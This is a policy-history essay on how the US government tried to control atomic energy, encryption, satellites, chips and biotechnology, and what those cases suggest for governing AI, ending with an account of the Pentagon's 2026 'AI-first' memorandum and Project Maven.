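The armed forces had three ways to influence the commission. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application. The commission also had to consult the Military Liaison Committee, whose members came from the War and Navy Departments, on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee disagreed with the commission, it could go to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, either of whom could take the matter to the president for a final decision. The commission's scientific advisers, all civilians, had no comparable right of appeal.

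On paper, this arrangement meets the definition of civilian-led governance, because the military could advise and complain but not decide. However, the act let the president order the commission to give weapons to the armed forces, or authorize the armed forces to make their own. Control could therefore shift substantially toward the military without any change in the law.

### How civilian the commission was

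The commission spent its early years mostly on weapons. Oppenheimer, who chaired its scientific advisory committee, later testified that the committee had decided at the outset that the commission's main job was to supply many good atomic weapons. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and thousands before the end of the 1950s. The commission paid for them from its own budget, so the armed services had little financial reason to ask for fewer.

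The clearest test of the commission's independence came after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, when the government had to decide whether to start an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The scientific advisers and three of the five commissioners opposed the programme, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading members of Congress wanted the bomb. In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead, and the commission built it. Civilian command of the military was never in doubt, since Truman was an elected civilian. But he had overruled the commission, which was supposed to lead on atomic energy, on the largest question it ever faced.

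Custody of the weapons also moved away from the commission. Truman worried that the military might use them too soon, so the commission kept almost the whole stockpile while he was president. From Eisenhower's presidency on, the military held nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb. The military still needed the president's authority to use them.

Secrecy may have mattered more than any of this. The commission inherited the wartime system of keeping each group from knowing what the others knew, and Zaidi and Dafoe show that this left the government badly informed. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, told him how few there were. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb.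 Bush and Conant had put the American lead at three or four years, which proved about right, but secrecy rules made it hard for anyone to challenge Groves's estimate. He based it partly on his effort to corner the uranium supply, which he would not discuss because it was a state secret.

This complicates Ding and Dafoe's suggestion that a state in full control of its nuclear arsenal may have no externality left to correct. The American state owned everything, yet one part of it still withheld information from another that they both needed. The Joint Chiefs officially complained that Groves was denying them intelligence.

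The secrecy was also inconsistent. Groves supported the August 1945 publication of the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The first edition mentioned the reactor problem at Hanford. Groves had the passage cut from the second, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

In 1954 the commission used its security system against Oppenheimer, its best-known adviser. The 1946 act required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would see restricted data. Oppenheimer had left-wing connections from before the war, which the government knew about when it hired him, and he had opposed the urgent hydrogen bomb programme. After a hearing that ran from April 12 to May 6, a board voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commissioners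 then voted four to one the same way. No general took part in either vote. Civilians ended his government career, partly over advice he had given them. In 2022 the secretary of energy voided the decision because the process had been unfair. Who controls clearances probably matters to whether a civilian agency will protect dissenting experts, since an adviser without one can't see the restricted information under debate.

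By 1954 private nuclear power looked feasible, but the complete state monopoly prevented it. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies build and own reactors under licence, while keeping the Military Liaison Committee and the rules on restricted data. The act also provided for hearings and court review, which gave outsiders a way to challenge the commission. The government gave up its monopoly on owning reactor fuel ten years later.

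After the change, the commission was supposed to both help a nuclear industry grow and decide whether that industry's reactors were safe. Critics said it was too lenient with the companies it was promoting. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's rules for considering environmental harm did not meet legal requirements. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. Another agency took over research and the weapons plants, and was soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, a civilian department that still makes American nuclear weapons.

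### The Baruch Plan

While Congress argued over domestic control, American officials were working on a much more radical plan to put the most dangerous parts of the field under international ownership. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and Lilienthal. Oppenheimer wrote much of its report. He and his colleagues thought inspections alone would not stop a country from cheating, so they proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own the world's uranium mines and all the plants that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the system collapsed.

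The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would still have let countries own power reactors, because it assumed that "denatured" fuel would be hard to turn into a weapon. This guess about future technology turned out to be wrong, as other scientists and Groves pointed out soon after the report was released.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed the plan. Under his version, no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape punishment for violations, private companies would keep much of the mining, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. He presented it in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting instead with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of all existing bombs within three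 months, while keeping the veto. Only the United States had any bombs. On December 31 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. One was the order of the steps, since the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its research and its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that American ignorance of these two things was all the Soviet Union had to bargain with.

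Inspection was a deeper problem, because inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have learned where the Soviet facilities were, and so what to bomb. It's hard to see what arrangement would have given the Americans enough access without leaving the Soviets too exposed to attack.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. After August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials supported the talks only as long as the United States gave up nothing, because they expected to keep their lead for many years. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered little because, under any voting rule, the only real remedy if a great power broke the agreement was the threat of war.

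The fight over the domestic law made policymaking on the international plan somewhat worse. Scientists who might have examined the plan more closely were busy lobbying for McMahon's bill. Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control tended to side with it on international control too. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan without very different relations between the two countries.

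Zaidi and Dafoe's more hopeful lesson is that the plan got as far as it did. A government with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world formally proposed to give it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. Fear of the bomb, a terrible war and respected scientists made this possible for a few months, but support was shallow and faded as relations with Moscow got worse. The crisis also made violent ideas respectable, and in the same years some generals argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side, so the details of how people behaved are more trustworthy than any general law about the outcome.

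### What carries over to AI

The conditions that made the monopoly possible are mostly missing for AI. The government is one customer among many. Private companies already own the technology and sell it to the public, so a government takeover would mean taking working businesses from their owners. Funding has also shifted to private companies. According to Phenomenal World, four American companies together spent several times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project on AI in 2025 alone.

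In AI, the closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a few countries, most of them American allies, dominate chip production, while software is cheap and spreads easily. Chips therefore give governments something physical to control. But strict control would be expensive from the start because chips have so many civilian buyers, whereas locking up bomb material in 1946 disrupted almost nobody.

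Verification also looks harder for AI. An explosion or a uranium plant is difficult to hide completely, and Zaidi and Dafoe think outsiders can check nuclear developments more easily than AI developments. They add that additional nuclear weapons have much less value once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack. AI has no obvious equivalent, so rivals may never reach a point where they feel they have enough.

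Two of their contrasts have weakened since 2021. They described AI as much more open than nuclear technology, but leading labs now keep their best models' weights secret, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos. They also thought the interests of today's great powers were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946. That is less obvious after several years of chip controls and Chinese restrictions on minerals.

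The institutional problems carry over to AI more readily than the technical ones, because they come from the way governments work. If officials judge an AI system by secret tests, the people who can see the results will have the kind of advantage Groves had, and outside experts will find it hard to prove them wrong. An agency that both promotes AI companies and checks their safety would have the same conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

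Denatured fuel may also have a parallel in AI. It would be convenient if developers could remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep its useful ones, since governments could then control only the dangerous ones. The planners of 1946 based their division between military and civilian atomic energy on a similar hope, before anyone had shown that denaturing would work.

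## Cryptography, satellites and chips: state attempts to hold technologies that spread

The atomic monopoly lasted as long as it did partly because businesses had no use for atomic bombs. The United States has also tried to control technologies that businesses wanted and that foreign firms could learn to make. The government owned very little of the encryption, satellite and chip industries, so it used licences, technical standards, research money and trade agreements. Encryption is probably the most similar to AI, because it is mostly knowledge and software, which people can copy at almost no cost.

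### The Data Encryption Standard

Cryptography turns messages into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Until the 1970s the field was dominated by the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. A small commercial market existed, but the best methods were secret, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

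In 1973 and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, invited proposals for a single method to protect the government's unclassified data. The best proposal came from IBM. The bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it, and in 1977 the bureau issued the result as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

Much of the argument about DES concerned the length of its key, which is a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. An early IBM design used 128 bits, but DES used only 56. Critics suspected the NSA wanted a key short enough for its own computers to find. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient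 but had not tampered with the design.

An internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, shows that the length of the DES key was negotiated. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford's alumni magazine that the NSA tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48 and compromised on 56. Each eight-bit difference changes the number of possible keys by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, so DES was 256 times easier to search than the 64-bit version and 256 times harder than the 48-bit version the NSA wanted.

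Most participants at a 1976 workshop thought a special machine for trying all the keys would cost $10–12 million to build and take between six months and ten years to finish a search. A large government might pay for that, but a company that wanted to read a competitor's mail probably wouldn't. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, later said the agency had looked for a level of encryption that would protect people and companies against anyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break it.

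Some of the NSA's suggestions also seem to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, a mathematical shortcut that few outsiders knew about. The NSA had asked IBM to keep some of what it had learned private, so IBM would not explain all its design choices, and critics could not tell a protection from a hidden weakness. The agency's two missions may explain why it closed a shortcut that any clever mathematician might have found but left open an attack that mainly required money.

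### Pressure on university researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. They had no access to classified work, but the NSA regarded the technique as classified.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published Hellman's articles, warning that such publications might violate arms-export rules. Reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had written on his own initiative, but the letter still worried people. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, though Hellman recalls him adding that the university would defend him in court but couldn't go to jail for him. The lawyer advised two of Hellman's students not to speak at a conference that October,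 so Hellman presented their work while they stood beside him on stage. The government took no action.

The government also had a firmer legal tool, the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets it order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret. The NSA used a secrecy order against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, another order, against a group of private inventors, ended in October 1978 after the NSA decided the danger was less severe than it had first thought. In that case, at least, the agency seems to have imposed secrecy before properly assessing the risk.

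Inman first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptographic research, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over trade and research. He settled for a voluntary system under which researchers, starting in 1980, sent their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency asked for few changes, and the National Research Council saw no sign of lasting harm to academic work.

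Atomic secrecy had mostly applied to people whom the government employed or supervised. The cryptographers worked at universities and needed no rare material. After *Scientific American* described the RSA public-key system in August 1977, the system's three inventors at MIT received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

The NSA also influenced cryptography less openly, through research funding. It reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds university research. When Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, applied for a grant, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Adleman protested because he feared his research would be classified. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would keep funding the field, so researchers who didn't want the NSA's money could still apply to the foundation.

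The NSA had earlier approved a grant proposal from Ronald Rivest, another RSA inventor, because its wording was too general to reveal any threat. Rivest used the grant to develop RSA. A funder can only steer research if it recognizes the importance of that research in advance, which is hard with basic science.

### Encryption as a munition

The NSA could influence what companies sold, even though it couldn't stop the research. The government classed most encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it, and the department relied heavily on the NSA's advice.

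These licences were a heavy burden for ordinary businesses. Each one covered a particular product and a named customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Software companies often sold through dealers and didn't know who the final customer was. For dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department licensed, officials considered whether a foreign company would make the sale if an American one couldn't, but the munitions law had no such provision.

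*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains how export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It had to build security into a product from the start, and making a stronger version for Americans would have been expensive and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was worse. Companies therefore tended to sell the weaker product to everyone, and the government got much of the effect of a domestic encryption law without asking Congress to pass one.

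Both authors worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company that wanted looser rules, so they weren't neutral. But a National Research Council panel with much closer ties to the government agreed with them on this point in its 1996 report. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen experts had security clearances. Many opponents of the controls expected the panel to support the government, but it found that export policy was holding back strong encryption at home and recommended loosening the controls.

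In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. DES keys were 16 bits longer, which made 65,536 times as many possible keys, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years. Even 40-bit encryption could cause the NSA trouble if enough people used it, because the agency's equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second and couldn't do that well without reading them.

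### The Clipper chip

Also in 1992, AT&T announced a telephone that used DES to encrypt calls. Officials worried that a mass market for such telephones would defeat lawful wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House announced an alternative called the Clipper chip. It used 80-bit keys, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. But under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key, split into parts that investigators with legal authority could combine to listen to calls.

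Clipper thus offered customers better protection against everyone except the US government. Nearly all the written comments on the proposal opposed it, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few others wanted it. Foreign companies had reason to avoid a telephone whose keys the US government held, and the encryption method was secret, so independent experts couldn't examine it freely. In 1995 the Pentagon specified 750,000 units of a related device for its messaging system, but demand within the government didn't spread to private buyers.

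A civilian agency was formally in charge of the standard. In the mid-1980s the NSA had announced that it would stop endorsing DES products and would instead promote secret designs that didn't work with them, which alarmed banks that had already bought DES equipment. Partly in response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for unclassified standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards.

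NIST then signed an agreement with the NSA in 1989 on how they would work together. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that negotiations under this agreement could delay, change or end a NIST standard without the oversight the law required, although officials at both agencies disagreed. Congress had given NIST legal authority, but most of the expertise remained at the NSA. The NSA designed Clipper's encryption method and kept it secret, even though NIST was responsible for the standard.

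### How the controls fell apart

In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them, in a book with a typeface that was easy to scan into a computer. The government restricted the program in electronic form but didn't challenge the book, probably because the constitutional protection of free speech clearly covers books.

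Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code electronically. He won in a district court and then, in 1999, in a federal appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could review the case. Before the review, the government issued new export rules, and the court accepted the government's request to declare the case moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether such controls violated free speech.

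The Clinton administration moved most encryption licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. This was less of a victory for the civilian side than it sounds, because the licensing staff moved too and the Justice Department gained a role. For two years, companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government dropped this approach in September 1998 and allowed freer export of 56-bit products, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

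Washington also tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits. But each country applied the rules at its own discretion. European governments became much less willing to follow the US after details emerged about Echelon, a US-led interception network that targeted commercial communications.

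In 1999 a bill to loosen American controls on encryption exports passed five committees of the House of Representatives. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The regulations of January 2000 let companies export most retail encryption products after a one-time review, and key length no longer mattered much. The European Union removed controls among its members and close partners that June, and the United States followed with similar rules in July.

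Commercial demand probably did the most to defeat the controls. Researchers had been publishing strong encryption methods since the 1970s, but the controls survived while few businesses cared about them. Online commerce gave large companies a reason to object, and members of Congress had reason to take their complaints seriously. Foreign competition made the controls more costly, because European or Asian firms could take the sales that American firms lost. Published code made the controls hard to enforce, because programmers abroad could add encryption to an open-source operating system that had left the United States without it.

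The courts mattered mainly because of how they might rule next. According to Diffie and Landau, the government feared that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code. The armed forces also had a reason to want looser export controls. They hoped to save money by buying commercial software, but companies had little incentive to build strong security into it while they couldn't export the result.

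The way officials defended the policy may have weakened it further. They didn't want to talk publicly about spying on friendly governments, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Their proposals then shifted from the broad interception that intelligence agencies wanted towards what the police needed, such as court-ordered access to a suspect's messages. Diffie and Landau think the agencies fought less hard as a result.

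The state still kept a good deal of control. The administration changed the regulations before Congress could change the law, and so kept the power to tighten them again. It continued to review products before export and kept stricter rules for sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, which are a main target of American interception. A 1994 law had already required telephone carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. Some companies also cooperated willingly. Leung found that less visible service providers gave the NSA user data, while consumer companies such as Apple and Google publicly said they would never do so.

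Inman later said that encryption had spread more slowly and done less damage to intelligence work than he had feared. His priorities also changed. After the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, he said that if he were making the decision again, he would want to know how quickly strong encryption could reach companies.

### Satellites

Congress tightened the rules on satellites at about the same time as it pushed to loosen those on encryption. In the mid-1990s American manufacturers were launching some of their commercial satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. Two launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, and American companies helped to investigate. Many members of Congress suspected that the companies had taught China things that would also improve its missiles. The Commerce Department had only recently taken over licensing commercial communications satellites, and Congress ordered them back onto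 the State Department's munitions list from March 1999.

American manufacturers blamed the change for lost business. Their share of world satellite revenue fell from well over half to well under half within a few years, according to industry figures. But the telecommunications boom collapsed in the same period, and European manufacturers were becoming more competitive anyway. Customers worldwide ordered only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could change the percentages substantially. The figures also depended on whether analysts counted sales to the US government, which was unlikely to buy satellites from foreign companies.

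The behaviour of European manufacturers is more persuasive evidence. Some began to advertise satellites with no controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without the US government's permission. The manufacturers probably wouldn't have done this if the controls hadn't mattered to buyers. This shows that American suppliers lost some sales because of the rules, but not how many.

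In January 2013 Congress allowed the president to move satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial ones returned to Commerce Department licensing in 2014. The ban on exports to China remained. The strict rules lasted fifteen years partly because Congress had written them into law, so the administration couldn't loosen them by regulation, as it had done with encryption. Another reason is that aerospace firms, including newer ones such as SpaceX, depended on government orders, as Leung found, so they could complain about the rules but couldn't risk falling out with the government.

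### Chips and the rivalry with Japan

In the 1980s, US chip policy was mostly meant to save the American chip industry. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips, and several American producers had left the business. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips below cost. A side letter said foreign producers were expected to get 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan wasn't complying and put tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Foreign producers reached the 20% share in late 1992. In the meantime, memory chips had become more expensive, which hurt American computer makers.

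In 1987 fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium for improving chip manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members contributed a similar amount. The consortium later focused on the companies that made chip-production equipment. Federal funding ended in 1996.

American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, but it's hard to say how much SEMATECH or the trade agreement contributed. Japan's economy had slumped, South Korean companies were taking over the memory business, and American companies had moved into more profitable products such as processors. The American companies kept control of the research and of what they sold, so through SEMATECH the state paid to keep a supplier in business but got little say over the technology.

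Ding and Dafoe think it made sense to treat chips as a strategic asset. The industry had high barriers to entry, its products improved many other industries, and only a few factories could make some of the chips that weapons needed. They also approve of the US decision to protect supercomputers more actively than steel, because experience with one generation of supercomputers helped companies build the next.

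But they think Washington chose badly overall. Besides machine tools and the rayon fibre that the Pentagon nearly lost, they cite biotechnology. Four influential reports called it a critical technology, mainly because of its medical uses, but none assessed whether medical research needed more money. A congressional study found that private efforts in medicine were already succeeding, and suggested moving some federal funds to biotechnology for farming, chemicals and waste management.

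The Pentagon missed an opportunity with software. It created its own programming language, Ada, to bring order to its systems, but the office responsible for spreading it never had a budget above $7 million. Ada also made it harder for the armed forces to benefit from commercial software, which was improving faster. One defence official admitted that almost any existing language would have worked better.

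Ding and Dafoe trace such mistakes to the lack of a clear standard. A national panel that started work in 1990 to identify critical technologies never stated its criteria, so the choice was up to its thirteen members. The people who drew up the lists tended to name whatever seemed most important, without asking what would go wrong if the government did nothing.

This verdict is somewhat circular, because they judge the choices by their own formula. Their evidence about consequences is mixed. Limits on machine-tool imports held back new suppliers in countries such as Belgium and Italy, and those suppliers would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. But Japan's economic troubles later weakened its machine-tool industry, so the danger faded without better American policy. They also cite research finding that the critical-technology lists had little formal effect on policy, so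 any bad choices on them probably did limited harm.

### Biotechnology

Biotechnology took a different course because civilian scientists and science agencies led from the beginning. In the 1970s researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some worried about the risks, paused certain experiments and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss safety. The National Institutes of Health, the civilian agency that pays for most American medical research, issued rules the next year and made them a condition of its grants.

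The military had less reason to get involved in biotechnology than in cryptography. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, banned biological weapons while the field was still young. Leung argues that for decades this discouraged governments from seeking a military lead. Private investors put in large amounts of money after the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism in 1980.

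Security concerns grew after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. New laws restricted some foreign researchers, and the government set up an advisory board on research that others could misuse. It also limited funding for certain experiments. Much of this still relied on grants and committees at research institutions, which the civilian agencies already used.

### How well Leung's model fits

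Leung's model covers seven kinds of help and conflict, which gives 21 predictions across her three cases. Of these, 16 came true. Four of the five failures concerned public anger or ethical clashes. The fifth was in aerospace, where the state and researchers didn't come into conflict over the spread of knowledge because most of the researchers already worked for the state or its suppliers.

Biotechnology companies working on defence against biological attacks attracted little public anger, because most people had never heard of them. Cryptographers seldom fought with technology companies over ethics, because the two groups were usually allied against the government.

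She had also expected the state's goals to stay the same over time, which was only partly right. Economic growth became more important to the government in cryptography, which began as a military field, while military strength and security became more important in biotechnology, which began as a civilian one. This suggests that a technology's origins affect government policy for a long time but don't fully determine it. Frontier AI models came mostly from private companies with civilian customers, so it would fit the pattern if military interest grew later, as it did in biotechnology.

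Sixteen out of 21 is a good result, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy. Some of the predictions, such as that private research funding will grow once there are products to sell, would hold for almost any successful technology.

### Comparing the cases

| | Atomic energy | Cryptography | Satellites | Chips (1980s) | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | Contractors in government plants | The NSA and its suppliers, then universities and software firms | Aerospace companies | Private chipmakers | Universities, then private companies |
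| Who bought it | The government | Governments, then businesses and the public | Governments and telecoms companies | Mostly computer and electronics makers | Mostly health care and farming |
| Scarce input | Uranium and the plants to process it | Expertise, at first | Specialized parts and rockets | Advanced factories and production skill | Little, apart from some dangerous microbes |
| Foreign substitutes | None until 1949 | Many by the 1990s | Some, mainly European | Japanese, later also Korean | Many |
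| Main state tool | Ownership and secrecy | Export licences and standards | Munitions licensing | Trade agreement and research money | Grants with safety conditions |
| Who led | A civilian commission that mostly served military needs | The NSA, through civilian departments | Congress and the State Department | Trade officials and DARPA | Civilian science agencies |
| Outcome | Weapons stayed with the state, but power reactors became a private business | Broad controls ended in 2000 and narrower ones remained | Strict controls lasted until 2014, and longer for China | The industry recovered under private control | Civilian oversight lasted, with added security rules |

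State control lasted longest where the government was the main customer and buyers had no other supplier. Changes over time within each case are stronger evidence for this than differences between cases. The American state dominated cryptography for decades while governments were almost the only buyers, and lost control once banks and internet companies needed encryption. The government gave up its monopoly on nuclear reactors when private companies saw a market for nuclear power, but kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, which had no private market.

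A scarce physical input also helps a government control a technology, because officials can guard uranium more easily than an idea. Scarcity alone isn't enough, though. Chip factories were scarce in the 1980s, but some of the best were in Japan, so Washington had to negotiate.

A technology's importance to national security is a poor guide to how long control will last. Strong encryption threatened one of the NSA's main sources of intelligence, but the agency couldn't stop it from spreading. Encryption policy changed little when licensing moved to the Commerce Department, and much more when businesses gained enough support in Congress.

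Governments had more success when they tried to control something narrow that most civilians didn't need, such as bomb material or equipment for protecting national communications networks. If the same holds for AI, a state can control advanced chips, or the models it orders for its own armed forces, more easily than general models with millions of users. General models would be even harder to control if foreign developers offered good substitutes.

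Five cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Commercial demand and foreign supply often grew together, so it's hard to separate their effects. These cases are also famous largely because people fought over them in public. If the government quietly kept some other technology to itself, few historians would know to include it, so the sample may make state control look weaker than it is. All five cases are American, and other governments might have used ownership or censorship where the US used licences. Records can also take decades to come out, and the public learned about the bargaining over the DES key more than thirty years after it happened.

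### Oil as a comparison for AI

Oil may be a better guide to how governments will deal with the AI industry than nuclear weapons, which people often compare with AI. Private companies have long produced oil and sold it to huge numbers of civilian customers, and armies depend on it too. The American government has used taxes, stockpiles, safety rules, wartime rationing and alliances with producing countries to secure its supply, while leaving most of the industry in private hands.

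Oil also meets all three of Ding and Dafoe's tests for a strategic asset. A few large companies dominate the world market, cheap energy improves the whole economy, and a hostile supplier can cut off supply. Before the Second World War, Japan got about 80% of its oil from the United States, and the American embargo of 1941 badly damaged its armed forces. The embargo also helped push Japan towards war, which is a reason to be cautious about cutting a rival off from something it considers vital.

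The comparison with oil works better for chips, which come from a few places, than for AI models. But a country burns its oil and soon needs more, while its chips keep working for years. A chip embargo therefore takes effect more slowly than an oil embargo and gives the target more time to build its own factories. Trained models differ even more from oil, because a thief can copy one and the owner still has it.

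Even if AI develops as oil did, some governments may take it over. Mexico, Iran and Saudi Arabia took over their oil industries during the twentieth century, often from foreign companies. The United States had less reason to do so because its large domestic producers generally served its needs. The nuclear comparison remains more useful for thinking about a catastrophic accident or attack, because oil has never given a small group of people the means to kill millions.

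## What the US military and intelligence agencies want from AI, in documents, budgets and use

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force in a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026). The Trump administration also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War. The memorandum is probably the most direct public evidence of what the military wants from AI, because it contains orders with deadlines as well as broader goals. Budget requests show which of these goals officials are willing to fund, and accounts from the war with Iran give some idea of how the military already uses AI.

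### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth called military AI a race, and in one place an "AI arms race", without arguing that it was one. The unclassified text names no rival, though it has a classified annex. FPRI (2026), an American foreign-policy think tank, takes the rival to be China and sees the race as one to adopt AI, in which the side that learns and fields the fastest wins. This sounds like Ding's argument that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. But Ding was writing about whole economies over decades, and Hegseth wanted results within months:

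- Within 30 days, every service, command and defence agency had to name at least three AI projects to speed up, and the services had to hand over current catalogues of their data.
- Within 90 days, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had to set tests of "model objectivity" for use in purchasing.
- Within 180 days, officials had to start putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
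- Within six months, seven lead projects had to give their first demonstrations to users.

Three of the seven projects concern fighting. One pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new tactics, another improves simulations, and a third develops AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own) for everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Two concern intelligence, and one of these is meant to turn information about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". The last two give the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models and automate office work.

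Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A company that kept its best model from the military for a few months would therefore do badly on this criterion, whatever its reasons. An official told the New York Times that the department had recently installed a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release (*U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

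The "any lawful use" clause matters most for who controls AI, because it prevents a company's terms of use from forbidding things that the law allows. The law is then the only limit on how the military uses the company's AI, and Congress and the courts have decided little about AI so far. Anthropic's refusal to accept such terms started its dispute with the Pentagon.

Hegseth also weakened the department's internal limits. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into statute, including the department's own safety rules, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so he was accepting some risk of misbehaviour in exchange for speed.

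The department publishes strategies like this partly to tell Congress why it needs money and to tell rivals that it is strong. Cooper's admission about Japan showed that officials sometimes exaggerate a foreign threat to win a budget. The contract clause is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than the language about a race, because the department risked losing a supplier by insisting on the clause, and soon lost one.

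### From the Third Offset to Project Maven

American defence officials wanted AI long before chatbots became popular. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The idea was that the United States had twice made up for the size of Soviet forces with better technology: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. China and Russia were catching up in precision weapons, so the Pentagon needed a new advantage, which it hoped to find largely in autonomous machines and in teams of people and machines.

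Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led this effort, set up Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's first job was to train software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. The best image-recognition researchers worked for technology companies, so the Pentagon turned to those companies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's reliance on Silicon Valley for its core AI skills to this decision.

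Google was Maven's main industry partner. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work, and in June the company decided not to renew its contract. This was perhaps the high point of the influence that Leung attributes to researchers. But Palantir, a data-analysis company with few such objections to military work, soon took over Google's part, so the protest did little to stop the project.

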